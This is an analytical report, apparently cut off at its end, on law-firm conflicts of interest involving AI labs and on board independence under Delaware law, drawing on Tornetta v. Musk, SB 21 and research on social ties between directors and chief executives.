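Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz has repeatedly opposed Musk, who once sued the firm. Wachtell has since handled OpenAI's largest fundraising deals and helped defeat Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. It was the second major case that Wachtell partner William Savitt had won against Musk, according to LawFuel's *The OpenAI Defense*. Savitt could use what he had learned about Musk's habits in court, because a lawyer owes no loyalty to a former opponent.

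The labs don't always use the same few firms, and they can find separate lawyers when they want them, even for a copyright case. When the journalist John Carreyrou and other authors sued several AI companies, Anthropic hired White & Case, Perplexity hired Mayer Brown, and Meta used Dunn Isaacson Rhee, according to *Anthropic enlists lawyers from White & Case for defense in copyright suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

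### How the conflict rules work

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules for lawyers. Each state adapts them, and lawyers must follow their state's version. Rules 1.6 to 1.10 cover confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep all information about a client's matter confidential unless the client consents or an exception applies. A lawyer who learned of a safety flaw at one lab generally could not warn a second lab that had the same flaw. The ABA's version allows disclosure to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California's version allows it only to prevent criminal acts likely to cause such harm.

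The next step is to check for a conflict between current clients. The ABA's *Rule 1.7* recognizes two kinds. The first is direct adversity, where the lawyer acts for one client against another. Suing a client is the obvious example, even if the lawsuit is unrelated to the lawyer's work for that client. Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.7* adds the less obvious example of cross-examining a client who is a witness in somebody else's case. The second is material limitation, a significant risk that duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, will hold the lawyer back. A lawyer who would hesitate to give one client the best advice because it could hurt another has this kind of conflict, even if neither client is acting against the other.

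Lawyers also have to establish who the client is. *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.7*, Ohio's version of the rule, makes this the first step in the analysis. A company's lawyer does not automatically represent its parent, its subsidiaries or its owner. Musk and SpaceX can therefore be different clients, although a court may treat work against one as work against the other if the facts tie them closely enough.

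Clients can consent to many conflicts of interest. The lawyer must reasonably expect to serve each client well, no law may forbid the work, and the lawyer cannot represent both clients in a case where one is suing the other. Each affected client must also give informed consent, which means it understands the risks and the alternatives. The ABA's rule lets a client agree orally if the lawyer confirms it in writing. California requires both the explanation and the consent to be in writing.

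Large firms often ask new clients to consent in advance to the firm later opposing them on behalf of other clients in unrelated matters. Courts are more likely to uphold such a waiver if the client has its own lawyers and often hires outside firms, as the big labs do. But in 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a broad waiver because the firm, Sheppard Mullin, had not told one client that it already represented that client's opponent.

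A lawyer's duties to a client continue after the work ends, though they become narrower. Rule 1.9 bars a lawyer from opposing a former client in the same matter or a substantially related one without the client's written consent. The lawyer may oppose that client in an unrelated matter but may not use its secrets against it.

Rule 1.10 extends most conflicts from one lawyer to the whole firm, which lawyers call imputation. If one partner cannot take a case, a colleague in another city usually cannot either. The main exception is for a lawyer who brings a conflict from an earlier job. The new firm can still take the case if it notifies the former client and sets up an ethical screen, which keeps the lawyer away from the case, its files and its fees. California allows this only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter. A screen alone does not fix a conflict between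 two current clients, although a client may require one as a condition of its consent.

Quinn Emanuel, which has represented Musk, is defending OpenAI against a trade secrets lawsuit by Apple. That work does not look directly adverse to Musk, since Apple is not suing him. But his company SpaceXAI is pursuing its own trade secrets claims against OpenAI, and a ruling against Apple that made such claims harder to prove could also help OpenAI against SpaceXAI. This would be a positional conflict, in which a lawyer's argument for one client damages another client's case elsewhere. The rules allow most positional conflicts, but not where a win for one client would seriously weaken the other's case. If Musk was only a former client by July 2026, the firm had more freedom. The public reports mention no objection from Musk or OpenAI, and firms rarely publish their clients' waivers.

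Lawyers can also change sides on an issue between cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Taps Two Boutique Law Firms for Apple, OpenAI Battle*, three partners at the firm Axinn helped defend Google against antitrust claims before joining the team suing Apple and OpenAI on behalf of Musk's X and xAI. This is ordinary in litigation, and a company may prefer a lawyer who knows the other side's arguments.

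### Why competitors can usually share a lawyer

Under the standard comment on Rule 1.7, representing competing businesses in unrelated cases is not ordinarily a conflict. In *Competitor and Other "Finite-Pie" Conflicts* (2007), the law professor Wolfram examined the exceptions and concluded that competing clients create a conflict only if their interests clash in the matters the lawyer is handling for them.

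In *Curtis v. Radio Representatives* (1988), a law firm had helped several competing broadcasters get or renew licenses from the same federal agency. One of them refused to pay the firm, claiming a conflict of interest. The court found none, since each station could get its license without another losing one. A different ruling would have made it almost impossible to run a specialist practice. The court added that a conflict could exist if two stations' signals interfered with each other and the firm took one client's side.

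*Maritrans v. Pepper, Hamilton & Scheetz* (1992) reached the opposite result. A law firm had spent years shaping the labor policies of Maritrans, a tug-and-barge company, to help it compete. The firm then secretly began doing the same for Maritrans's main rival. Pennsylvania's highest court upheld an order stopping the firm, because it had learned things about Maritrans that would have been very useful to the rival. Wolfram had been an expert witness for Maritrans, but the distinction in the article does not depend on that case alone.

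Latham's copyright work for OpenAI and Anthropic mostly resembles *Curtis*. Both labs want judges to find that AI training is lawful, and a win for one would usually help the other. But the Financial Times reports that Gass's team has embedded lawyers with the technologists at some of its clients to study how they train their models. If a firm used what it learned at one lab to help another train more cheaply, the facts would be much closer to *Maritrans*.

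Gass also advises clients on partnerships that avoid litigation. If two labs wanted an exclusive license to the same publisher's archive, a firm negotiating for both would face a direct conflict. A federal court described a similar problem involving two shopping centers competing for the same major tenant.

Clients can demand more loyalty than the rules require. Insurance companies often insist that their law firms never represent people bringing the kinds of claims the companies insure against, and a lab could likewise require its lawyers to refuse work from other labs. Wolfram argues that a lawyer who hears a client state this expectation must agree, object or withdraw, rather than quietly ignore it.

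### When one client's settlement hurts another

Fair use, the defense most AI companies rely on in copyright cases, permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original work, so two labs can have conflicting interests even when they make the same argument.

Suppose one firm represents labs A and B in separate lawsuits by authors. The authors offer to settle with A if it pays $1.5 billion and licenses their books for future training. The license would help show that authors can sell training rights, which would weaken B's argument that its copying harmed no market.

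| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Damages if it loses | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance of losing if A does not settle | 30% | 25% |
| Expected cost if A does not settle | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected cost if A settles | $1.5 billion | $7 billion, because B's chance of losing rises to 35% |
| Effect of the settlement | Saves $1.5 billion | Costs $2 billion |

On these figures, the firm should advise A to accept, but B would want A to refuse. This may not be direct adversity, because A is not making a claim against B. The conflict is a material limitation if the firm might recommend the offer less strongly to protect B.

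The firm needs both clients' informed consent to continue, but B cannot understand the risk without knowing about A's secret talks. Rule 1.6 stops the firm from telling B unless A agrees. If A refuses, the firm cannot properly ask for B's consent and will probably have to withdraw from at least one case. An advance waiver might cover the situation if it described this kind of conflict clearly enough.

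Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement had a weaker effect on its rivals than the one in the example. The judge had already ruled that most of Anthropic's training was fair use, and the settlement dealt with the remaining claims about illegal downloads. It still set a price for those claims of about $3,000 per work, according to Susman Godfrey's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the firm that led the case against Anthropic. Susman Godfrey also leads the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft, so the lawyers who oppose the labs overlap too. There is no public evidence that concern for OpenAI affected the advice Anthropic received.

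### When a client objects

A client that believes its lawyer has switched sides can ask the judge to disqualify the firm. Several recent cases involve Quinn Emanuel. They don't show how often the firm has conflicts, because large litigation firms handle many cases and some disputes end quietly without a ruling.

In July 2026 a federal judge in California removed Quinn Emanuel from a copyright case between two real estate data companies, CoStar and CREXi. The firm had started defending CREXi in December 2025 while still representing CoStar in an employment case, according to *Calif. Federal Court Disqualifies Quinn Emanuel as Defense Counsel* (Black, 2026). It got permission to leave the employment case in February, telling the court that CoStar denied ever accepting the firm's terms of engagement. Leaving that case did not prevent its disqualification from the copyright case. Courts generally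 refuse to let a firm turn a current client into a former one by dropping it for a more attractive client.

CoStar and CREXi had also argued over whether an advance waiver or an ethical screen could fix the conflict (Daily Journal, *CoStar accuses Quinn Emanuel of disloyalty in DQ fight*, 2026). CREXi said CoStar had raised the issue for a "tactical advantage" (Varona, *CREXi Fights Bid To Disqualify Quinn Emanuel In CoStar IP Suit*, 2026). The judge found that CoStar had not given the informed written consent that California's strict duty of loyalty required (Daily Journal, *Judge disqualifies Quinn Emanuel from representing CREXi in CoStar copyright fight*, 2026).

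Two months later, a Texas federal court removed the firm from a defamation case against Muddy Waters, an investment research company. Quinn Emanuel had earlier represented Muddy Waters in a related government investigation and had received relevant confidential information, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel DQ'd In Defamation Case Over Stock Reports*. The conflict in CoStar's case instead concerned loyalty to a current client.

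Other attempts to disqualify lawyers failed. A Delaware judge let Quinn Emanuel keep representing the payroll company Rippling after its competitor Deel objected (Berg, *Deel Loses Bid To DQ Quinn Emanuel In Trade Secrets Fight*, 2026). Investors suing Musk over Twitter wanted his lawyer Spiro removed because he might also be a witness, but the judge refused because Musk had consented and the investors had not shown "palpable prejudice" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Back Attempt to Drop Spiro as Investor Suit Lawyer*, 2025).

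A law firm can face a request for disqualification over a company it never represented. In February 2026, three partners at Kirkland & Ellis spoke for half an hour with an executive of Adaptamed, a medical records company that wanted to sue a competitor for stealing trade secrets. A mutual connection at an investment firm had introduced them. Kirkland then learned that the competitor, Commure, was its client. Adaptamed asked the court to disqualify Kirkland, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland Should Be DQed Over Conflicts, Says IP Theft Plaintiff* (2026). Kirkland answered that it had warned the executive not to share confidential information, had received nothing disqualifying, and had screened off the three partners. The labs share many investors who could make similar introductions, so a lab looking for a lawyer should name its opponent before describing its case.

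Disqualifying a law firm protects the client that objects, but it hurts the firm's other client as well as the firm. CREXi had already changed lawyers once when it had to do so again, nearly six years into the lawsuit. An opponent can therefore benefit from threatening disqualification even when no secret has leaked, so judges have to look for tactical motives as well as real conflicts.

### Law firms that own shares in clients

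Silicon Valley law firms sometimes invest in the startups they advise. Investment partnerships linked to Wilson Sonsini hold less than 0.01% of Anthropic, according to Bar & Bench's account of Anthropic's listing documents. At market estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, a 0.01% stake would be worth $150 million to $200 million. The partnerships' stake could be worth far less, since the documents give only an upper limit.

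Rule 1.8 allows a lawyer to buy a stake in a client if the terms are fair, the lawyer explains them in writing, the client has a chance to consult another lawyer, and the client consents in writing. Owning shares can align the firm's interests with the client's, but it can also make the firm too eager for a share sale to go ahead when good advice might be to delay it or disclose an embarrassing risk.

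Wilson Sonsini also defends OpenAI in the case about practicing law without a license. The firm's partnerships may therefore gain if Anthropic outperforms OpenAI, another of its clients. A narrow case about one insurer gives the firm little opportunity to affect that competition, so the danger is small. The danger would be greater if the firm advised OpenAI on prices or product launches.

Anthropic's listing also shows how companies can limit conflicts of interest by using separate law firms for different parties. Cravath, Swaine & Moore advises the co-founders on governance, and Cleary Gottlieb advises the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Wilson Sonsini helped set up the trust in 2023. If that firm now advised the company, the founders and the trust together, it would represent every side in any dispute among them over control of Anthropic.

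### Moving in-house

Bloomberg Law found former Durie Tangri associates working directly for Google, Meta and Amazon, and three of the firm's alumni at OpenAI: Allyson Bennett, Galia Amram and Annie Lee. The legal profession's rules generally forbid agreements that would stop a lawyer from practicing after leaving a job, so a lab cannot rely on an ordinary noncompete to keep its lawyers from joining a rival.

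Lawyers who change employers still have to keep their old clients' secrets. Wolfram cites a 1997 case in which a retailer's general counsel left for a competitor. The court let the lawyer take the job but barred them from negotiating for store locations that the old employer occupied or was bidding on. A similar order could keep an AI lab's new lawyer out of talks with a publisher or chip supplier that the previous employer was also seeking a deal with.

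In-house lawyers also choose outside firms. Seth Weissman, a former general counsel of several technology companies, told Bloomberg Law, "Companies hire lawyers, not law firms." OpenAI employs three Durie Tangri alumni and gives much of its litigation to the firm that absorbed Durie Tangri. Friendship may have helped the firm get that work, but so would a reputation for winning this kind of case, and nothing public shows who chose it. A chief executive's personal lawyer can also join the company, as Musk's former divorce lawyer did at Tesla. That raises a different question, whether the lawyer will stand up to the boss.

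### Sharing a defense without sharing a firm

Labs can coordinate their defense even if they hire different lawyers. A client's confidential talks with its lawyer about legal advice are normally privileged, so an opponent cannot force either of them to reveal what was said. Disclosing it to an outsider usually ends the protection, but the common-interest doctrine makes an exception for separate clients who share a legal interest and exchange the material to pursue it.

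Two labs facing the same authors could exchange draft arguments about fair use and keep them privileged, but copying in their lawyers would not protect an ordinary business discussion. For this protection, New York generally requires a pending or reasonably expected lawsuit, while California's test is whether sharing the material was reasonably necessary to get legal advice.

The arrangement can save money and help smaller companies learn from bigger ones, but it can become awkward if the companies later fall out, since each has seen some of the other's thinking. The risk is greater for two clients who share one lawyer on the same matter, because in a later lawsuit between them, neither can usually withhold their joint discussions with that lawyer from the other.

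### Scarce expertise, common mistakes and leaks

The best argument for sharing lawyers is that the cases are difficult and the possible losses are huge. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that damages in one case could in theory reach $1.5 trillion, although one of its analysts called this extreme and probably unlikely. An experienced lawyer can also help judges learn how the technology works. A strict ban on serving competitors would leave most labs with less experienced lawyers and favor whichever company hired the specialists first.

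If the same lawyers tell five labs that copying books from pirate websites is a tolerable risk, all five may do it. But similar legal arguments are weak evidence of a shared lawyer's influence. Any competent defense lawyer would consider fair use in a case about AI training, and a higher court's ruling on fair use would affect every lab, whichever firms the labs had hired. The labs have also made different choices. Anthropic paid to end its largest copyright case, while OpenAI kept fighting the New York Times.

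No public case shows a law firm passing one frontier lab's secrets to another, and lawyers who did so could lose their licenses, clients and fees. Unintended leaks are harder to rule out. In August 2026 an intruder used one Quinn Emanuel account to reach stored files, including documents about Muddy Waters, according to LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel Breach And Disqualification* (2026). The firm said the breach involved a single software application. Nothing connects the breach with OpenAI or Musk, but a firm is a more valuable target if it holds several labs' secrets.

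Law firms' own use of AI could also expose one lab's secrets to another. In 2025 Latham had to admit that Claude had produced a false citation in an expert's report for Anthropic, according to *The Perils Of Using AI (As Learned By Lawyers Representing Anthropic)* (2025) by Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm that sues other AI companies. Latham was using Anthropic's product on Anthropic's own case, but a firm that used Claude on OpenAI's confidential files would be sending them to a competitor's computers. Contracts can restrict what the competitor does with the files, but OpenAI would probably still want to know that its lawyers were using Claude.

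Conflict rules can also make it harder to challenge a lab. OpenAI uses more than a dozen of the largest US law firms, and none of them could normally sue it on behalf of a newspaper, an employee or an injured user without OpenAI's consent. That would be true even if OpenAI had hired every firm only for its skill. Large publishers have found capable lawyers elsewhere, including Susman Godfrey and a former attorney general of New Jersey. A whistleblower with little money and no prospect of a billion-dollar settlement has fewer firms to choose from.

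## When does a friendship or business tie stop a director being independent?

A director who is friends with the chief executive can normally stay on the board and keep voting, whereas a lawyer with a conflict of interest must get the affected clients' consent or withdraw. The friendship becomes a legal issue only if it stops the director being independent, meaning free of ties that would bias their judgment on the matter at hand. Stock exchanges and courts test for independence differently, so a director can pass one test and fail the other.

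### The stock exchanges' checklist

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and each lists ties that prevent a director from counting as independent. Under Nasdaq's rules, directors are not independent if the company employed them within the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any one year of that period for anything besides board service. They are also not independent if a close relative was an executive officer of the company, or if they run a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more.

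These rules cover jobs, money and family, and mostly concern ties to the company rather than to its chief executive. A director could vacation with the chief executive every year and invest in all of the executive's other businesses without breaking any rule on the list. The exchanges also tell boards to consider other relationships that might interfere with a director's judgment, but the director's own colleagues decide whether any do. The checklist's main advantage is that a company can apply it with little effort before appointing anyone.

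### How Delaware's courts judge the whole relationship

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, hears most disputes about directors' loyalty. Its judges ask whether a director could decide the particular matter on its merits, given everything known about the director's relationship with the person who stands to gain.

Whether directors are independent can decide a lawsuit over a deal. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), if most of the directors who approved the deal had a stake in it or lacked independence from someone who did, the court doesn't give them its usual deference and applies a much stricter test called entire fairness. The defendants then usually have to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

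Independence can also determine whether a lawsuit gets started. A claim that directors harmed the company belongs to the company, so a stockholder must first ask the board to bring it. The stockholder can skip this step only if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. When deciding whether the stockholder can skip it, the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

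In 2003 the court had to decide whether two Stanford professors were independent enough to judge insider trading claims against Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other Oracle directors. Oracle had brought the professors onto its board and asked them to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the two investigators. Another was an alumnus who had given the university millions of dollars. Ellison's foundation had also given millions, and he had discussed giving much more. Both professors had tenure and neither needed the accused directors' money. The judge, Leo Strine, still refused to follow their recommendation, reasoning that people care about colleagues and institutions as well as income. He did not accuse the professors of bad faith, and a year later he ruled for the defendants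 on the insider trading claims.

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court held that friendship alone was not enough to stop a director being independent. A stockholder in Martha Stewart's media company wanted to sue Stewart over the damage from her sale of shares in a drug company, and argued that her friends on the board could not be impartial. The complaint described shared social circles, a wedding reception and a magazine article about one of the friendships. The court required facts suggesting that a director would rather risk their own reputation than the relationship. The burden of proof explains much of the contrast with Oracle. Oracle's investigators had to prove their own independence, whereas the law presumed that Stewart's fellow directors were independent until the stockholder gave reasons to doubt it.

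Three later rulings showed what kinds of ties could be enough to stop a director being independent. In *Sanchez* (2015), a stockholder challenged a $78 million deal between an energy company and a private firm owned by its chairman's family. One director had been the chairman's friend for more than 50 years and worked full-time for a company the chairman had influence over. The trial judge weighed the friendship and the job separately and found that neither was enough. The Supreme Court reversed because the judge should have weighed them together.

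*Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) concerned the games company Zynga, which let its founder, Mark Pincus, and other insiders sell shares early, before the price fell sharply. One director owned a private plane with Pincus. The court thought this was unusual and suggested a close friendship, since co-owners of a plane must cooperate to use it. Two other directors were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture firm that owned part of Zynga and had backed a company co-founded by Pincus's wife. The firm had also invested alongside Reid Hoffman, a Zynga director who had sold shares. Zynga's own board had not classed the two partners as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which counted heavily against their independence in court. The ruling matters for venture capital because investors and founders who expect to do more deals together have a reason to stay on good terms.

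In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the leaders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The trial judge had found that the complaint raised doubts about the independence of one director too few for the suit to proceed. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, finding reason to doubt the independence of a director who was the company's former finance chief. He had worked there for decades and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him. He had once voted against the chief executive on a question about the executive's role, but the court did not think this proved he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive.

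A stockholder still has to show that a tie mattered to the director. In a 2021 case over Facebook's plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control, a stockholder argued that Peter Thiel, then a director, was beholden to Zuckerberg partly because the association with Facebook brought Thiel's venture firm good deals. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the complaint didn't allege enough facts to cast doubt on Thiel's independence.

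The stockholders' victories in *Sanchez*, *Sandys* and *Marchand* only allowed their lawsuits to continue. The rulings did not establish that any director had favored a friend.

### Tesla's board and Elon Musk's pay

*Tornetta v. Musk* did go to trial, and Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, the Court of Chancery's chief judge, heard five days of evidence. Her opinion, *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al* (McCormick, 2024), contains unusually detailed findings about the friends, investors and staff around Elon Musk. The case was about Tesla, but Musk was also running SpaceX and co-chairing OpenAI's board at the time.

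In January 2018 Tesla's board approved a plan that would give Musk options on up to 12% of the company's shares if its market value reached $650 billion and it met targets for revenue or profit. The plan was worth as much as $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median pay plan for comparable executives. Musk and his brother, Kimbal, did not vote. The other six directors taking part, who had help from Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, all voted for it.

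| Person | Money | Personal ties | Court's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias, lead independent director | Over $1 billion in Musk's companies; Musk put $4 million into his funds | Close friend; shared vacations and Christmas; once lent Musk $1 million | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis, compensation committee chair | At least $75 million in Musk's companies other than Tesla | Knew Musk for over 15 years; close friend of Kimbal | Beholden to Musk in this decision |
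| James Murdoch, director | About $35,000 in cash for board service in 2017 and 2018 | Friend; family vacations in Israel, Mexico and the Bahamas | Not independent |
| Robyn Denholm, director | Board pay from 2014 to 2017 valued at $17 million; some of the options later brought in $280 million | None outside the board | Beholden to Musk in this decision |
| Brad Buss, director | About 44% of net worth came from Musk's companies | None | Beholden to Musk in this decision |
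| Linda Johnson Rice, director | None that compromised her | Friend of Gracias, not of Musk | No compromising ties |
| Todd Maron, general counsel | Reported to Musk | Musk's former divorce lawyer | "Totally beholden" |

Gracias was the easiest case. He testified that investing in Musk's companies had given him "dynastic or generational wealth". McCormick found that either the money or the friendship would have been enough to end his independence, citing *Sandys* on business networks and *Sanchez* and *Marchand* on personal ties. She dismissed the stockholder's evidence that Ehrenpreis had once expressed his love for Musk on Twitter and proposed a romantic dinner, calling it "just a bad joke".

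The decisive evidence about Denholm, Buss and Ehrenpreis was how they behaved. Musk proposed the plan's main terms to Ehrenpreis in a phone call in April 2017, asking for 15% of Tesla's shares in return for $750 billion of growth. The committee did not seriously consider any other size. By December Musk had lowered his request without being pressed, which he described at trial as "me negotiating against myself". He also changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings about the plan.

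The committee did not compare the plan with other chief executives' pay in the usual way. Directors worried that Musk's other companies took up too much of his time, but nobody proposed requiring him to spend a minimum amount of time on Tesla. Maron testified that this would have been "like saying goodbye to Elon". Ehrenpreis said of the talks, "We were not on different sides of things."

Maron's role shows that a personal tie can matter even when the person has no vote. He worked for Tesla, but he carried messages between Musk and the committee and prompted the directors to act when Musk wanted to move faster. He also drafted many of the documents that the defendants later offered as proof of a fair process. Maron said he and Musk did not socialize, and he saw no active conflict between Musk and the company. McCormick thought Maron could not help the board handle a conflict he was unable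 to see.

The directors argued that they had worked on the plan for nine months and that a board has to get along with its chief executive afterward. They also said the plan was a good bargain, because Musk would get about 6% more of Tesla only if he added $600 billion to its value. McCormick answered that Musk had said he intended to stay, and that he already owned 21.9% of the company, so each $50 billion increase in its value would make him more than $10 billion richer even without the plan.

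Stockholders other than the Musk brothers had approved the plan, with 73% of their votes cast in favor. This approval could have shifted the burden of proof to the stockholder who sued, but only if the voters had the important facts. Tesla had told them that every member of the compensation committee was independent, and had left out the April call. McCormick said the company could have described the relationships and explained why the board did not consider them a problem.

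Denholm's case shows how much a director's independence depends on the decision. In an earlier lawsuit over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, another Delaware judge had called her "an independent, powerful and positive force". McCormick accepted that this was true in 2016 but found that she had behaved differently over Musk's pay. Because findings about the same director can change, it is hard for a company to plan around the test.

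Johnson Rice had no compromising ties to Musk and still voted for the plan, so friendship alone may not explain the result. McCormick's explanation was partly that Musk was a "Superstar CEO", someone directors consider so essential that they hesitate to challenge him. AI founders may have the same effect on their boards, and replacing a founder's friends with strangers would not necessarily remove it.

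### What the appeal left standing

McCormick canceled Musk's pay plan in January 2024. Tesla then formed a committee of two directors to consider moving its legal home to Texas, and the committee also considered Musk's pay. One member, Joe Gebbia, stepped down because of possible concerns about his independence, so a single director finished the work. Stockholders were sent a copy of McCormick's opinion and approved the pay plan again that year, but she declined to change her ruling.

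The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) reversed the plan's cancellation and awarded only nominal damages. Musk had met every target by January 2023. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2025), canceling the plan could not return everyone to where they had started, and the shares he already owned were not payment for his work. The firm had represented Sequoia Capital, which supported the appeal.

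The justices did not decide whether Musk had controlled the board or whether its members were independent. They had "varying views on the liability determination", as quoted in O'Connell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package* (2025). Wilson Sonsini, which had advised Tesla while the company was designing the plan, also notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* that the opinion did not change the liability rulings.

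The higher court neither approved nor rejected McCormick's findings about the directors, which she made as the trial judge after hearing the witnesses. A future court could view similar ties differently. Musk kept the whole award, so even a stockholder who proves at trial that directors were not independent may recover almost nothing for the company.

### Delaware's 2025 law

The day after McCormick's ruling, Musk called for Tesla to move to Texas, and other companies also considered leaving Delaware. *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, describes the state's later decisions as protecting its reputation among businesses amid concerns about companies leaving. In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which made it easier for boards to protect deals with insiders from challenge.

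SB 21 brought the courts' test closer to the stock exchanges' independence rules. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the exchange's rules, the law now presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal they are not a party to. Where a controlling stockholder is involved, the director must also meet the rules in relation to that stockholder. A stockholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" (quoted in Sidley's *Heightened Means Heightened*) about a material interest or relationship.

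The law also changed who counts as a controlling stockholder. Someone with less than a majority of the votes now generally needs at least a third of them, plus power over management. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would have been too little. A stockholder could still have challenged his pay plan as a deal with an officer, but could not have relied on McCormick's finding that Musk controlled Tesla with respect to the plan.

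A Clearway Energy stockholder challenged the law while suing over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling stockholder. He argued that the law took away the Court of Chancery's traditional powers and wiped out existing claims, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, so the new rules also apply to many older deals, though not to lawsuits filed on or before February 17, 2025.

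The first ruling on the new presumption came that June, in a case about a stock award to the founder and chair of Fidelity National Financial, an insurance company. Nine of its 11 directors counted as independent under the exchange's rules. Ra (2026) reports in *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* that the judge held the presumption also applies when a court decides whether a stockholder may sue without first asking the board. The section of the law that creates the presumption does not mention that step. The stockholder could not overcome the presumption. Sidley points out that directors who award themselves pay must still prove it is fair.

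Under SB 21, Gracias would have started with a strong presumption in his favor, since Tesla called him its lead independent director. A court could still have found that a billion dollars and 20 years of friendship overcame that presumption. But the stockholder would have needed those facts before the lawsuit properly began, and many of them came out only in testimony. The law also narrowed the records that stockholders can usually inspect before suing. They can get the questionnaires in which directors describe their own ties, but generally not executives' emails.

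The new presumption gives directors more certainty in an industry where many people know each other, and it discourages weak lawsuits. But it also gives more weight to a board's own opinion of a colleague, and the test the board applies does not list friendship. Alphabet's directors can benefit if the company's board has classed them as independent, but OpenAI's cannot while the company is private. Tesla and SpaceX are now incorporated in Texas, so the presumption does not cover their directors.

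### Do social ties make boards more lenient?

The exchanges leave friendship off their lists, which would be right if it had no effect on directors. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether it does at the 100 largest US companies on the Fortune list, using data from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director and chief executive as socially tied if they shared at least two of six things: military service, a university attended at about the same time, a home region, an academic field, an industry, and a close connection to the same third person.

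By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when Hwang and Kim also excluded directors with social ties. At Cardinal Health, a drug distributor, ten of the 13 directors in 2000 were independent by the usual definition, but only five of those ten had no social tie to the chief executive. One of the other five had the same hometown and university as the chief executive and had given the chief executive's son a job.

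Chief executives, whose pay averaged $12.8 million a year, earned about $3.3 million less when most directors were independent in both senses. Independence in the usual sense alone made no significant difference to total pay. Boards with more social ties also cut pay less when the share price fell. The companies that paid extra were later somewhat less profitable, which fits lenient supervision better than a tough job or an exceptional chief executive.

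However, Hwang and Kim measured shared background, not friendship. Their measure would count two strangers as tied if they came from the same region and had both studied economics, but it would not count a yearly vacation together. It also mixes friendship with expertise, since about 65% of the directors with social ties worked in the chief executive's industry.

Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Governance*, used a larger sample, the companies in the S&P 1500 index, and looked at directors' ties to chief executives through jobs, other boards, education, clubs and charities. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with such ties. To test whether the ties affected a company's value, Fracassi and Tate examined what happened when directors died or retired, since these departures often have little to do with the company's performance.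 They found that ties to the chief executive reduced a company's value, especially where other checks on management were weak. Companies with more ties also made more acquisitions that lost value for shareholders. Studying deaths and retirements gives better evidence of cause than simply comparing companies, though some directors may retire because they see trouble coming.

Other studies suggest that connections are not always a sign of favoritism. A study of 22,074 directors at 3,114 companies, described by Knowledge at Wharton, linked closer connections between directors and chief executives to higher pay. But *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex* (Engelberg, Gao and Parsons, 2009) found that each extra connection to an executive or director outside the company added about $17,000 to a chief executive's pay, whether or not the company was well governed. Some companies may therefore be paying for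 useful contacts. Who knows whom also matters. Research summarized in the University of South Carolina's *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay* found that pay matched shareholders' returns more closely when independent directors had long relationships with one another.

### When a friendly board gives better advice

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive may withhold information from a board that is likely to use it to interfere. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of the information they need to give good advice, so a friendlier board can learn more and advise better, even though it supervises less strictly.

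James Westphal surveyed chief executives and outside directors for a 1999 study and found that social ties between them led to more advice without reducing supervision. But the people he surveyed may not have noticed their own leniency. Breno Schmidt's 2015 study of acquisitions used share prices. Investors reacted better to deals by companies whose boards had social ties to the chief executive when advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when the company most needed supervision.

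For an AI lab, the choice between a friendly board and a stricter one depends heavily on whether directors have other sources of information. Suppose a friendly board learns of 80% of serious safety problems and acts on half of those, so it deals with 40% of the total. A stricter board learns of only 40% but acts on 90% of those, so it deals with 36%. If the stricter board can also question engineers and hire its own experts, it might learn of 70% and deal with 63%. These percentages are made up, but they suggest that a lab should give independent directors direct access to its staff instead of relying on friendship to keep them informed.

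A board can also take advice from directors who are the chief executive's friends but keep them out of decisions about the chief executive's own interests. At Tesla, however, the compensation committee members with the closest business ties to Musk, Gracias and Ehrenpreis, led the work on his pay, while Denholm and Buss could choose whether to attend the working group's meetings.

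## What did OpenAI's 2023 board dispute show about ties?

Tesla's directors had close ties to Elon Musk and hardly bargained with him over his pay. OpenAI's board had weaker ties to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Three of its six members were outsiders who owned no shares in the company, and they and a co-founder voted to fire him. Altman was reinstated within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

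### Who was on the board

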